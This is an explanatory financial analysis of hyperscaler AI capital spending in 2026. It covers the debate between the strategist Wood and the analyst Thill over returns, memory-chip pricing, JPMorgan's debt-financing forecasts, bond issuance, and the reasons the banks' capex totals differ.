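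龙's *Jefferies警告“2008时刻”* reported Wood's evidence from October. The average price of AI tokens had fallen 52% since May, to $0.98 per million. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, the leading Chinese models processed 76 trillion tokens in a week, compared with 14 trillion for the leading American models.

OpenRouter's customers can easily change models, so they probably care more about price than businesses that buy directly from a developer. Falling prices also hurt AI developers before they hurt hyperscalers, because American cloud companies can rent out servers to run Chinese models. The hyperscalers lose money if OpenAI and Anthropic can't pay their bills, or if cheap models need so much less computing that data centres stand idle.

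### Why memory makers gain

Wood's other premise is that much of the money goes to the makers of DRAM (dynamic random access memory), which holds the data a processor is using. AI chips need a lot of DRAM, much of it high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked right beside the processor. A processor is useless without memory, so a hyperscaler that has already ordered processors will pay a very high price for DRAM.

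Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron control 95% of the DRAM market, according to the Japanese bank MUFG (2026). There were 12 suppliers before 2012. Manufacturers could once fit 50% to 100% more memory on each silicon wafer every year, which increased supply without new factories. According to Lokmat Times' *AI capex boom strains hyperscalers' cash flow* (2026), Jefferies thinks those gains have ended, so more supply now requires more factories. The manufacturers also invested too little after the downturn of 2022–23, and MUFG expects meaningful new capacity only in 2027–28. Until then, a buyer who rejects one supplier's price has only two other major suppliers to try. DRAM contract prices rose by roughly 95% in the first quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures in Tom's Hardware.

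Most of a price rise is extra profit for the manufacturer. If it costs $60 to make memory that sells for $100, the profit is $40, and a 50% price rise increases it to $90. IT-Online reported in August that Micron's revenue had risen 346% in a year and its net income 1,398%, so Micron was keeping more than three times as much of each dollar of sales as profit. Net income rose by almost 400% at SK Hynix and by 487% at Samsung.

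Jefferies assumed that memory makes up 30% of the hyperscalers' capex. If capex takes 92% of operating cash flow, memory takes 28% (0.30 × 0.92). The assumption is reasonable. MUFG's estimate is about a third, and Bank of America's February figures imply about 26%. Any further rise in memory prices then increases the cash-flow share, even if the companies buy exactly the same equipment:

| Further rise in memory prices | Extra cost of the same equipment | Cash-flow share |
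|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92% |
| 25% | 7.5% | 99% |
| 50% | 15% | 106% |
| 100% | 30% | 120% |

Large buyers have signed three- to five-year agreements with memory manufacturers to secure supply. Jefferies thinks this is making the memory industry more like TSMC, which expands once customers have committed to buy. Memory makers used to guess at future demand and often built too much. The agreements shift some of the risk of overbuilding to the buyers, who may have to keep buying memory even if demand for AI is weaker than expected.

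Memory makers could still overbuild. Investors reacted coolly when Micron raised its planned investment by $5 billion to more than $25 billion, and when SK Hynix committed over $8 billion to new equipment. They remembered earlier booms that ended in a glut. Global Semi Research's *Memory Chipmakers Aren't Spending Too Much* (2026), however, argues that the companies are spending too little. If the new factories open in 2027 and 2028, prices may fall, and the hyperscalers would then get more equipment for their money.

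Wood also describes the boom as a transfer of wealth from American technology companies to chip makers in South Korea and Taiwan, but shareholders in both groups became much richer. According to his figures, reported in News Arena India's *AI capex cycle likely to end with market pushback* (2026), the value of the South Korean and Taiwanese stock markets rose by about 206%, from $3.2 trillion at the start of 2023 to nearly $9.8 trillion. The four hyperscalers' shares rose by about 180% over the same period. If the hyperscalers conclude that they have overinvested, the memory makers will lose their largest customers.

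### Thill's reply

The Irish Times' *Google outpaces rivals as Big Tech’s AI spending plans rise to $725bn* (2026), a reprint of the *Financial Times* article, reports Thill's argument that recent revenue growth suggested the big companies "can shoulder" the cost. Tom's Hardware reported that he thought the growth justified the cost. That is a stronger claim, because a company can shoulder a cost with money from any part of its business, but an investment is justified only if it earns enough itself.

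The April results clearly supported the weaker claim. A rough test of the stronger one is to compare new cloud revenue with the cost of new equipment. Quarterly cloud revenue was $7.7 billion higher than a year earlier at Google, $8.3 billion higher at Amazon and $7.9 billion higher at Microsoft, or about $96 billion a year in total. The three companies spent about $338 billion on capex in 2025. If that equipment depreciates by 16% a year, the rate implied by Goldman's mix of assets, depreciation comes to about $54 billion a year. The remaining $42 billion is 12% of the investment, and it has to cover electricity, staff and tax before there is any profit. The return could be higher, because some of the equipment serves search or shopping and some was not yet in use, but the growth Thill cited does not by itself justify the spending.

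Revenue has grown faster since then. Alphabet's cloud revenue rose 82% in the second quarter, according to saanyaojha's *Beat, Build, Bleed*. In March, *The 12x Bet on AI*, by the venture investor Tunguz (2026), estimated that hyperscalers were spending $12 on capex for every dollar of AI revenue, a bet that this revenue would grow fivefold within five years. *Madness and mayhem* (Azhar, 2026) found that AI revenue was running at $345 billion a year by October, 4.2 times the level a year earlier. Azhar's figure covers the whole AI economy and may count some money twice if it includes both what customers pay Anthropic and what Anthropic pays Amazon. Even so, it is the best evidence for Thill's side.

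In October, Wood questioned who was paying for the computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which was profitable, accounted for about half of the $2.34 trillion backlog at Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle. He reported estimates by Jefferies' own technology analysts that the two developers provided about 45% of Google Cloud Platform's revenue in the second quarter, 25% of Azure's and 6% of AWS's. Wood compared this to the property crisis of 2008, because the hyperscalers are building for customers who may not be able to pay. Some of the money is also circular, since hyperscalers invest in AI developers that then buy computing power from them. These concerns seriously weaken the revenue evidence for Google, but much less for Amazon.

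Wood's criticism of the companies' profits is less damaging to Thill's argument. In the year to June 2026, the combined profit of four hyperscalers rose by $222 billion. Their non-operating income, mostly paper gains on stakes in private companies, rose by $224 billion, and Wood concluded that such gains could explain all the growth in profit. That overstates the gains' effect if the $222 billion is an after-tax figure, because the gains are taxable too. Thill also relied on revenue, which does not include paper gains.

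Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president and chief investment officer, responded to Wood that demand exceeded the company's capacity. That shows customers want the computers, but Wood doubts whether they will pay enough. Marketstack's *The impossible maths of the impossible maths* makes the same distinction in a dispute over a *Financial Times* chart, noting that demand can arrive without bringing in enough revenue to cover the capex.

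The investment bank Panmure Liberum modelled returns on AI investment from 2025 to 2030 and found them negative at Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle and positive only at Amazon, according to IBTimes UK's *Is the AI Bet Starting to Crack?* That period may be too short, because if the model counts the full cost of servers bought in 2029, it includes only a year or so of their revenue.

### What could settle the disagreement

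Wood is a strategist, who advises investors on how to divide their money among countries and industries. He sees India as a possible winner if investors leave AI shares, and within AI he prefers infrastructure companies to hyperscalers, according to Outlook Money's *Jefferies’ Christopher Wood Sees India As A Potential Winner*. Thill is an analyst who covers individual companies, a job that mostly involves forecasting their sales and profits over the next few quarters. Cloud revenue could beat every forecast in 2026, and the hyperscalers could still lose much of their investment by 2030.

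Wood identified the dot-com boom, Japan's credit bubble and the American housing bubble before many of his contemporaries, according to Fortune (2025), but he has not said when the AI boom will end. In June he still saw "zero sign of AI capex slowing", The Tribune reported, and in July he wrote in his note that the key issue had always been "one of timing" (IANS, 2026). Without a date, his warning is hard to prove wrong and is little help to someone deciding whether to hold the shares for another year.

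Low returns in 2026 would not prove Wood right either. According to the wealth manager Charles Stanley, Amazon argues that AI resembles the early years of AWS, when investment came well before profit. The best evidence would be current earnings from data centres that opened in 2023 and 2024, but the companies don't report these. LPL Financial's *Beyond the Numbers* (2026) lists other factors that will decide the return, including how fully customers use the equipment, what they pay and whether revenue grows faster than the stock of assets.

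Cloud revenue from customers other than OpenAI and Anthropic would be especially informative. If it keeps growing quickly once computing power is no longer scarce, and older chips still rent for more than they cost to run and replace, the revenue will have justified the spending. Wood's prediction becomes more likely if OpenAI and Anthropic still account for most of the growth and still lose money.

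Memory prices may give an earlier sign, and Rothschild & Co's *Chips* (2026) puts them first among its indicators that the boom is ageing. But prices could fall either because new factories have opened, which would help the hyperscalers, or because the hyperscalers have started to order less.

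## JPMorgan and the bond analysts: how the spending will be financed

Wood and Thill disagreed about what the spending would earn. Bond analysts had the more immediate question of how the companies would finance it. By June, both Goldman and JPMorgan expected the hyperscalers to spend more in 2027 than their businesses would bring in, so the companies would have to borrow the difference.

On 16 June, JPMorgan strategists led by Tarek Hamid raised their forecast of worldwide AI capex through 2030 from $5.1 trillion to $5.5 trillion. They expected debt to finance about $4.1 trillion of it, according to the news aggregator Coinlive. The bank repeated the totals in its midyear outlook on 24 June, as Estrada reported in *AI spending boom accelerates as Big Tech pours trillions into infrastructure* (2026). In the outlook, the bank put hyperscaler capex at $650 billion in 2026 and more than $1.1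 trillion in 2027.

JPMorgan raised its November forecast by $400 billion, a small revision compared with the increases in other forecasts. Between December and May, the consensus for the five hyperscalers' 2026 capex alone rose by $228 billion, more than half of JPMorgan's increase for its whole forecast period. S&P Global (2026) put the consensus for the five companies' capex through 2030 at $5.3 trillion, almost as much as JPMorgan expected all companies worldwide to spend.

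### Why JPMorgan's 2026 figure is low

The $650 billion is less than the four largest companies said in April that they would spend, even without Oracle. JPMorgan may have counted only AI spending and left out things like Amazon's warehouses. If so, AI would make up a plausible 85% of the total, which is about $761 billion when Morgan Stanley's figure for Oracle is added to the midpoints of the four companies' plans.

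This explanation fits 2027 poorly. If $1.1 trillion were also only 85% of capex, the companies' total capex would be about $1.3 trillion, but Goldman and Morgan Stanley were forecasting a total of $1.1 trillion for the same companies at the time.

More likely, the 2026 figure of $650 billion was out of date, since it is close to the February consensus of $667 billion. By August, J.P. Morgan's *Top Market Takeaways* (2026), from the bank's wealth management business, was using a consensus of $791 billion for the same five companies. Reaching $1.1 trillion would require growth of 69% from $650 billion but 39% from $791 billion, and Morgan Stanley also expected 39%.

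### Why the companies keep building

JPMorgan expected the spending to continue mainly because it was profitable and easy to finance. The bank forecast that the hyperscalers' operating cash flow would pass $900 billion by 2027, according to *What bubble?* (Estrada, 2026). Lenders were covering more than 85% of a typical project's cost, and sometimes over 90%. JPMorgan's analysts saw the high debt as a choice, because companies could borrow while conditions were good and repay it later.

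They also found that investors were rewarding expansion. In some cases, investing $15 million per megawatt of data-centre capacity added $25 million to a company's market value, a gain the company would give up if it stopped building.

The $15 million per megawatt probably excludes the computers. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a 200-megawatt AI campus costs $8.2 billion, about a third of it for property and power. That third is nearly $14 million per megawatt, out of a total of $41 million. The example therefore fits a developer that constructs and leases the building better than a hyperscaler that also has to buy the chips. Investors had also become less tolerant of higher spending by July, when Alphabet raised its spending plan and its shares fell.

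None of these reasons to keep building would prevent a company from stopping, but contracts make stopping harder. The Federal Reserve counted more than $2 trillion of guarantees and purchase commitments at seven technology companies, on top of their leases, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Many are take-or-pay contracts, which oblige a company to pay for something even if it no longer wants it. Others guarantee a building's value, so the company has to make up the difference if the building turns out to be worth less. The total is the most the companies could owe, and it includes Nvidia and Broadcom, so the hyperscalers' share is smaller.

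### From a capex forecast to a borrowing forecast

To estimate how much a company will borrow, an analyst subtracts its operating cash flow from its capex, adds dividends and buybacks, and then subtracts whatever the company can draw from its cash reserves. The result is net new borrowing. The company sells more bonds than this because it also has to replace old bonds that fall due.

Here is the calculation for an imaginary company, before and after an analyst raises the capex forecast by 10%:

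| | First forecast | Revised forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Capex | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Minus operating cash flow | –$170 billion | –$170 billion |
| Plus dividends and buybacks | +$20 billion | +$20 billion |
| Minus cash drawn down | –$10 billion | –$10 billion |
| **Net new borrowing** | **$40 billion** | **$60 billion** |
| Plus old bonds to replace | +$10 billion | +$10 billion |
| **Bonds to sell** | **$50 billion** | **$70 billion** |

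Capex rises by 10% and net borrowing by 50%, because the business brings in no more cash than before and the company has to borrow every extra dollar. A small error in a capex forecast can therefore cause a large error in a debt forecast. The company could borrow less by cutting buybacks, which the hyperscalers had largely done already, or by selling new shares.

The actual gaps between operating cash flow and capital spending are now large. Amazon spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, about $35 billion more than its operating cash flow of $42.4 billion, according to Moltzen (2026) in *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge*. Alphabet's gap was $9.1 billion.

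JPMorgan's forecasts imply a combined shortfall of about $200 billion for the hyperscalers in 2027, before dividends and buybacks. Brill (2026), who manages corporate bonds at the investment firm Invesco, gives the same figure in *Who pays for the AI revolution?* Brill expects 2027 to be the worst year and free cash flow to be positive again by 2029.

JPMorgan's figure of $4.1 trillion in debt is hard to reconcile with that. If companies borrow that much of the $5.5 trillion, they need only $1.4 trillion of their own money through 2030, yet the bank expected the hyperscalers to generate more than $900 billion in 2027 alone.

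JPMorgan seems to have started from the cost of projects and the share that lenders will cover. If that share is 85%, loans of $4.1 trillion would finance about $4.8 trillion of building. This method gives a much higher figure than the hyperscalers' shortfall because developers borrow most of a data centre's cost even when the tenant has plenty of cash. The total may also count some borrowing twice, since developers often sell bonds to repay construction loans. The $4.1 trillion is therefore better read as the debt that lenders and investors will be asked to fund than as the increase in the industry's debt.

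More than half of it, $2.1 trillion, would be high-grade (investment-grade) corporate debt.

### How much the companies have borrowed

Morgan Stanley forecast in June that AI-related debt issuance would more than double to nearly $570 billion in 2026. *Global AI debt issuance to top $500 billion in 2026* (Ajmera, 2026) reports that borrowers had issued $236 billion by 31 May, four times as much as in the same months of 2025. That is $47 billion a month, and the forecast implied only $48 billion a month for the rest of the year, although the bank expected issuance to speed up in the second half.

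The latest total had passed the forecast with a month of the year left. Borrowers had issued $599 billion by 29 November, compared with $226 billion in all of 2025, according to 金融界's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026). The article doesn't identify who compiled the figures. June was the busiest month, with $115 billion, followed by November, with $80 billion. If the series counts the same debt as Morgan Stanley's, the four months in between averaged only about $42 billion, less than in the spring. Borrowing came in bursts, and Moltzen counted $50 billion plus €15 billion raised by just four companies between 29 October and 5 November.

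A month earlier, the Federal Reserve gave a higher figure of more than $680 billion by October. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) attributes the difference to definitions. The Fed counted debt tied to "advanced computing", including bonds that companies sell only to large institutions, but left out privately negotiated placements with a few investors. The $599 billion estimate includes some private debt. Neither total contains the other, so the difference between them doesn't measure any particular type of debt.

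Several narrower totals also appeared during the year. In early June, Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026) reported that five companies had raised $255 billion, more than twice as much as in all of 2025. In late October, Wallstreetcn reported that Bloomberg's count of bonds from hyperscalers and data-centre developers was six times as high as a year earlier.

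| Source | Total for 2026 | Up to | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | $236 billion | 31 May | AI-related debt worldwide |
| Axios | $255 billion | Early June | Debt and new shares of five hyperscalers |
| Federal Reserve | over $680 billion | October | Debt tied to advanced computing |
| Bloomberg | $368 billion | 29 October | Bonds of hyperscalers and data-centre developers |
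| 金融界 | $599 billion | 29 November | AI-related bonds, loans and private debt |
| Brill | about $229 billion | 30 November | Bonds of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle |

The $255 billion the companies had raised by June appears to include new shares as well as debt. Brill's bond figures for the whole year to November total only $229 billion, so at least $26 billion must have come from shares, unless the list leaves out some bonds. It may, since EconoTimes puts the five companies' bonds at between $228 billion and $296 billion.

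Brill's list is also a good test of JPMorgan's forecasts. The bank expected the hyperscalers to issue $150 billion of high-grade bonds in the United States and the equivalent of $100 billion abroad in 2026. By the end of November, they had issued $158 billion in dollars and about $71 billion in other currencies. Amazon issued $99 billion of this, and Microsoft issued none. JPMorgan was much less accurate about other borrowers. It forecast about $170 billion from data-centre and chip companies outside the main high-grade market, but subtracting the hyperscalers' bonds from the $599 billion leaves $370 billion. Part of that gap comes from high-grade borrowers such as Nvidia, which sold $25 billion of bonds in June.

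Nvidia's bond sale shows another limit of these totals, because its debt counts as AI-related but pays for none of the hyperscalers' capex.

### What bond investors think

Bond investors earn the same interest whether AI succeeds greatly or only modestly, so they care mainly about whether the borrower will repay. The largest companies look likely to do so. S&P Global's research division, which is separate from its credit-rating business, found that capex was higher relative to depreciation than at the peak of the dot-com boom, but that the financing was not yet as fragile. It saw the main risk as companies moving from cash to debt before the returns have justified the spending.

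Brill was similarly calm. The hyperscalers' debt had risen by $365 billion since the end of 2024, while their annual EBITDA had risen by $323 billion. That is a modest $1.13 of extra debt for each extra dollar of EBITDA, though EBITDA is a generous measure of earnings.

Oracle worried investors more. Its spread, the extra yield investors demand over government bonds, had widened as they began to question how much money it needed. According to Moltzen, Oracle's capex exceeded its operating cash flow by $5.4 billion, a much smaller gap than Amazon's. But Oracle is a much smaller company that already had heavy debts and, by Moody's count in February, the largest lease commitments of the five.

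The doubts had spread beyond Oracle by October. Wallstreetcn reported that the cost of insuring Meta's debt against default had also risen sharply. Data-centre developers with investment-grade projects were paying yields of up to 7.2%, and CoreWeave's bonds had fallen steeply. AI borrowing was only part of the cause, since high oil prices and a sell-off in French government debt were also unsettling the market.

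Bond investors can lose money even if every company repays its debt. When companies sell more bonds than investors want at current prices, they have to offer higher yields, and older bonds that pay less interest fall in price. If yields rise from 5% to 5.5%, a ten-year bond that pays 5% loses about 4% of its value, and a thirty-year bond loses about 7%. Morgan Stanley thought in June that expectations about supply were already moving bond prices more than the companies' finances were.

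So far, the damage has been limited. Brill noted at the end of November that spreads on investment-grade bonds overall were still just under 0.8 percentage points, even though AI accounted for about 31% of investment-grade borrowing by non-financial companies, according to the Fed. He expected bond prices to fall further as companies competed for money, and was holding back cash to buy later. He also said investors had become more demanding about terms and wanted faster repayment, more collateral, and finished buildings instead of construction sites.

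Higher yields will probably not stop the largest hyperscalers. An extra half a percentage point of interest on $250 billion of bonds costs $1.25 billion a year, which is trivial for companies that plan to spend $1 trillion. Higher rates affect a developer much more. If a data centre costs $100 million, the developer might borrow $85 million and collect $8 million a year in rent after running costs. At an interest rate of 5.5%, the developer keeps $3.3 million a year, a 22% return on its own $15 million. At 7.2%, it keeps $1.9 million and the return falls to about 13%. A 15% fall in the building's value would eliminate the developer's entire stake.

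Bond markets could therefore slow construction of leased data centres well before they affect what Amazon or Alphabet can buy for itself. Any losses would also be hard to trace. The Fed found that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier parts of developers' debt, and Governor Michael Barr warned that "it is hard to know where risk resides".

### The banks' own interest

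JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley forecast this borrowing and also earn fees from arranging it, and some of the bankers who arrange it comment publicly on the market. Wallstreetcn quoted John Servidea, a head of investment-grade finance at JPMorgan, who saw AI as a new long-term theme in the bond market. It also quoted Matteo Benedetto, who helps run Morgan Stanley's bond sales in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and who described November as a good time for companies to raise money early. If the fee were 0.4%, the banks involved would earn $1 billion from the $250 billion of borrowing that JPMorgan expected from the hyperscalers.

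A high forecast of borrowing is unlikely to help the banks win that business, though, because investors who expect many new bonds demand higher yields, which raises borrowing costs for the companies that hire the banks. The forecasts for 2026 also turned out to be too low or roughly right, so there is little sign that the banks inflated them.

There is reason to be careful with JPMorgan's claims that the spending is profitable and that high debt is a choice, because they help to sell bonds and nobody can check them until the data centres have been running for some years. The banks also have their own money at stake. According to the Fed, the largest American bank holding companies have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers and related borrowers, including private credit funds and utilities. When a developer sells bonds to repay a bank loan, the bank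 earns a fee and the bondholders take over the risk.

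## Why the banks' totals differ

Forecasts for 2026 circulating in the spring ran from $622 billion to $840 billion, and CNBC reported a range reaching $900 billion. Much of that spread comes from which companies each forecaster counted, how it treated leases and when it published, and less from different views of how fast the companies were building.

Three firms outside the big banks also published totals. In February, *Tech* (Chalfin and Pugh, 2026), a note for the credit research firm CreditSights, forecast about $750 billion. TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026) put the total for nine companies at $830 billion. *Hyper-scalers accelerate*, by the Dutch asset manager Robeco, gave $840 billion for cloud and data operators worldwide.

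Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars, and "US five" means Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Most of the 2025 figures are calculated from the 2026 forecast and its growth rate.

| Forecaster | Date | Companies | Type | Finance leases | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chalfin and Pugh | 9 February | US five | House | Probably in | 449 | 750 | – |
| Goldman Sachs | 25 February | US five | Consensus | Probably out | 412 | 667 | – |
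| Otto | 24 April | Unclear | Consensus | Unclear | 379 | 622 | – |
| Bank of America | 29 April | US five, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu | House | In for Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 479 | over 800 | over 1,000 |
| Evercore | By 1 May | Unclear | House | Unclear | – | – | over 1,000 |
| Jefferies (Wood) | By 1 May | Probably US five without Oracle | House | Unclear | – | 700 | 800 |
| Morgan Stanley | By 4 May | US five | House | Probably in | 449 | 805 | 1,116 |
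| TrendForce | 6 May | US five, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance | House | Mixed | 464 | 830 | – |
| Goldman Sachs | 7 May | US five | Consensus | Out for 2025, unclear for 2026 | 412 | 755 | 920 (June) |
| Robeco | Early May | Worldwide | Unclear | Unclear | – | 840 | over 1,000 |
| Goldman Sachs | 10 June | US five | House | Unclear | – | – | 1,100 |
| JPMorgan | June | US hyperscalers | House | Unclear | – | 650 | over 1,100 |

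### What the 2025 figures have in common

The 2025 column is the most useful for explaining the differences. The companies had published their 2025 results by April, so nobody was still forecasting that year. But the banks' figures for it range from $379 billion to $479 billion, and gaps that large must come almost entirely from counting different things.

Microsoft accounts for a large part of the differences between the banks' totals. According to GMT8 Press, the $190 billion it plans to spend in 2026 is a 61% increase, which implies that it spent $118 billion in 2025. TrendForce put the increase at about 130%, which implies $83 billion. The $35 billion difference is probably finance leases, which Microsoft includes in its capex. If so, TrendForce compared a 2026 figure that includes leases with a 2025 figure that excludes them.

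Forecasters can legitimately count cash purchases alone or add new leases, as long as they stick to one method. Epoch AI counts only cash purchases when it compares spending with incoming cash, because signing a finance lease takes little cash. It adds new leases to measure how much capacity the companies are acquiring.

With $35 billion or so for leases, most of the 2025 figures fit together:

| Step | Change | 2025 total | Who uses it |
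|---|---|---|---|
| US five, cash purchases | – | $412 billion | Goldman's consensus |
| Add finance leases, mostly Microsoft's | +$37 billion | $449 billion | Morgan Stanley, Chalfin and Pugh |
| Add Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu | +$30 billion | $479 billion | Bank of America |
| Add ByteDance | +$20 billion | $499 billion | – |
| Remove Microsoft's leases | –$35 billion | $464 billion | TrendForce |

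None of the forecasters published these steps. They come from subtraction, so they include any other differences in method. They imply that the four Chinese companies spent about $50 billion in 2025, which is consistent with TrendForce's figures. In August, its *AI Server Shipments Forecast Raised to Nearly 31% YoY in 2026* (2026) predicted that these companies' spending would grow by more than 80%, which would bring it to at least $90 billion. It also attributed nearly 90% of an $886.7 billion total to the five American companies, which leaves about $90 billion for the Chinese ones.

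Morgan Stanley's 2025 base is less certain than the other banks'. FXStreet (2026) described the bank's 2026 forecast as nearly double 2025 spending, which fits a base of $449 billion. But estimates of the boost to American growth use an increase of $370 billion, which would put the base nearer $435 billion.

A different base also changes the reported growth rate. investingLive (2026) compared the four largest companies' $725 billion with $360 billion in 2025, a base that implies spending more than doubled. The *Financial Times* calculated growth of 77% from a base of $410 billion.

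### Two figures of $670 billion

One of the $670 billion totals in circulation in April was the high-end sum for the four largest companies before they reported. The other was the $667 billion consensus for the US five, rounded up. They match because their differences happen to cancel out:

| Step | Change | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies, top of their ranges | – | $670 billion |
| Use the middle of Alphabet's and Meta's ranges | –$15 billion | $655 billion |
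| Add Oracle | +$51 billion | $706 billion |
| Remove Microsoft's finance leases | –$35 billion | $671 billion |

The result is within $4 billion of the consensus, which is closer than could be expected from a method that assumes Microsoft's leases in 2026 would be the same size as in 2025 and uses Morgan Stanley's figure for Oracle. The mix-up matters most when someone measures a change. Comparing Goldman's May consensus of $755 billion with the four-company total of $670 billion gives a rise of $85 billion, but about $51 billion of that comes from including Oracle.

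Similarly, $765 billion was both Morgan Stanley's forecast for five companies before the April results and the 2026 figure that Lee and Greenbaum calculated for the whole AI industry.

Otto gave a consensus of $622 billion, $45 billion below the one Goldman reported. Otto's figures imply growth of 64% and Goldman's 62%, so the analysts in Otto's consensus were no more cautious. Otto's consensus was lower because its total included less spending, probably leaving out Oracle.

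### Goldman's $755 billion and Morgan Stanley's $805 billion

The two totals cover the same five companies but differ by $50 billion, mostly because Morgan Stanley's figure for 2025 was already $37 billion higher than the consensus figure. Morgan Stanley expected slightly slower growth in 2026 than the consensus, 79% against 83%. At the consensus growth rate, its forecast would have been $822 billion.

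The analysts behind the consensus may have left leases out of 2026 as well. If they did, and the leases stayed the same size, only about $13 billion of the 2026 gap reflects different views on spending, and the rest comes from counting leases differently.

The consensus may include Microsoft's leases. The midpoints of the four companies' plans, plus $51 billion for Oracle, total $761 billion, which is close to the consensus and includes leases in Microsoft's share. Many analysts probably used Microsoft's $190 billion figure without adjusting it. If so, the $50 billion difference is a real disagreement, and the 83% growth rate is wrong. A rise from $449 billion to $755 billion is 68%, almost exactly what Bank of America expected for its own list of companies.

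Morgan Stanley was certainly more optimistic about some of the companies. Its chart totals $788 billion. Subtracting $190 billion for Microsoft and $51 billion for Oracle leaves $547 billion for Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, which is $27 billion above the midpoint of their combined spending plans and $12 billion above the top of the range. So the gap between the banks' totals probably comes partly from differences in what the banks counted and partly from differences in their forecasts, but the published figures don't show how much comes from each.

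### Dates, fiscal years and 2027

The date of a forecast could affect its total more than whether it included another company. The consensus for the US five rose by $88 billion between late February and early May, while including Oracle adds $50 billion to $60 billion. Any difference between a February forecast and a May one is therefore mostly due to timing.

Fiscal years matter less, but they can still shift a total by tens of billions of dollars. Oracle's year ends in May, and Morgan Stanley's chart shows it spending $51 billion in fiscal 2026 and $102 billion in fiscal 2027. Five months of the first and seven months of the second would come to about $81 billion for calendar 2026, $30 billion more than the chart shows for fiscal 2026. That is enough to explain why the chart's total is $17 billion below the bank's headline forecast. LPL Research also used fiscal years for its February total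 of just over $600 billion, which was based on Bloomberg medians, so the total included six months of Microsoft's lower spending from 2025.

Adding signed contracts to a forecast would change the total even more. Axios reported that the US five, Nvidia and Broadcom had agreed to buy $1.7 trillion of chips, memory and networking gear. Google's commitments alone had grown from $72.5 billion in 2025 to $707 billion. Much of the equipment the hyperscalers have ordered will become capex when it arrives, so adding these orders to forecasts for later years would count it twice.

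The banks' totals for 2027 differ mostly because the banks expect spending to grow at different rates. The June consensus was for growth of 22%, while Bank of America forecast about 25% and Morgan Stanley 39%. Starting from $800 billion, the gap between 22% and 39% is $136 billion, which is larger than the effect of any counting choice in the spring table.

Bank of America's forecast exceeded $1 trillion only because it included Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. Growth of 25% on $805 billion gives $1,006 billion, of which the three Chinese companies would account for about $44 billion. The bank's forecast for the five American companies alone was roughly $960 billion, only $40 billion above the consensus.

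### TrendForce's $957 billion

TrendForce's October forecast for 2026 was $957 billion, according to EconoTimes, $152 billion more than Morgan Stanley's in the spring. If the Chinese companies still made up about a tenth of TrendForce's total, they account for around $96 billion of the difference. The remaining $56 billion or so comes from TrendForce's higher forecast for the American companies, published more than five months after Morgan Stanley's.

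TrendForce's increase from $830 billion to $957 billion reflects higher expected spending by the same nine companies, since its forecasts in May, August and October all imply a 2025 total of about $465 billion. Before May, it had expected spending to grow 61% to about $747 billion. It also forecast more than the companies' own plans in some cases, expecting Amazon to spend more than $230 billion when Amazon was still planning about $200 billion.

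TrendForce's growth rate is less reliable than its total because the 2025 base is missing Microsoft leases. Adding them would lower the 2026 increase from 106% to about 92%. The same correction lowers the increase in the May forecast from 79% to 66%, which is again very close to Bank of America's figure.

TrendForce expects spending to rise 60% in 2027, to more than $1.5 trillion. It expects revenue from AI servers to grow by more than 90% but shipments by only about 36%, so the average price would rise by about 41%. This is partly because buyers are moving to bigger systems that fill a whole rack, and partly because memory and other parts cost more. Suppliers have also started asking for payment in advance, which brings spending forward without adding any servers. A bank that expected the same demand but lower prices would forecast a much smaller total.

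### How much of it is AI

News reports often treat all hyperscaler spending as AI spending. *Big Tech will spend nearly $700 billion on AI this year*, by *Fortune*'s Sharon Goldman (2026), did so after the April results. In August, economists at Goldman Sachs tried to measure AI investment itself. Joseph Briggs, who co-leads the bank's global economics team, started from a consensus of $794 billion for the hyperscalers and arrived at about $1 trillion worldwide, including $581 billion in the United States.

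Goldman Sachs described several adjustments:

- The economists subtracted what the hyperscalers had spent in 2022, because the bank's analysts think nearly all the growth since then has gone to AI.
- They added other American companies, using capex forecasts for listed firms and media reports for private ones. For the private firms, they counted all capex as AI.
- They added companies outside the United States that are exposed to AI. For these, and for less exposed American firms, they counted only spending above the 2022 level.
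- They removed finance leases where they could, since the owner of a leased data centre may already report the same equipment as its own capex.
- They divided the total between countries according to the announced locations of projects, mainly the hyperscalers'. They assumed that most other firms follow the same pattern but that Chinese and Korean companies invest outside the United States.

Goldman said its adjustments put the worldwide total about $200 billion above the consensus. It subtracted the hyperscalers' 2022 capex and added a larger amount for other companies. Vanguard puts the 2022 figure at $159 billion, which leaves $635 billion for the hyperscalers. Other companies must then have contributed about $365 billion, after leases are removed. About $419 billion of the final total is outside the United States.

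On this method, 80% of hyperscaler capex in 2026 is for AI. The figure depends on the assumption that ordinary spending, such as on warehouses and conventional servers, has stayed at its 2022 level. If ordinary spending had grown by 10% a year, it would now be $233 billion and the AI share would fall to 71%. But companies may have cut ordinary projects to make room for AI, which would push the share above 80%. Treating all hyperscaler capex as AI spending is therefore wrong by perhaps a fifth to a third, a smaller error than leaving out AI spending by everyone other than the hyperscalers.

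Subtracting the 2022 level also makes growth look much faster. On Vanguard's figures, hyperscaler capex rises 87% in 2026, from $416 billion to $777 billion. The part above the 2022 level rises 140%, from $257 billion to $618 billion.

Goldman checked its result in two ways. The first compared the gross profits of companies that supply the build-out with what analysts had projected in 2022. Using gross profit avoids the double counting that comes from adding up revenue. If a memory maker sells a $10 part to a chip company that puts it in a $40 product, their sales add up to $50, although the buyer has spent only $40. The second check used official data on American investment and estimated investment elsewhere from trade data, assuming that other countries' AI imports have the same relationship to their total AI investment as America's do.

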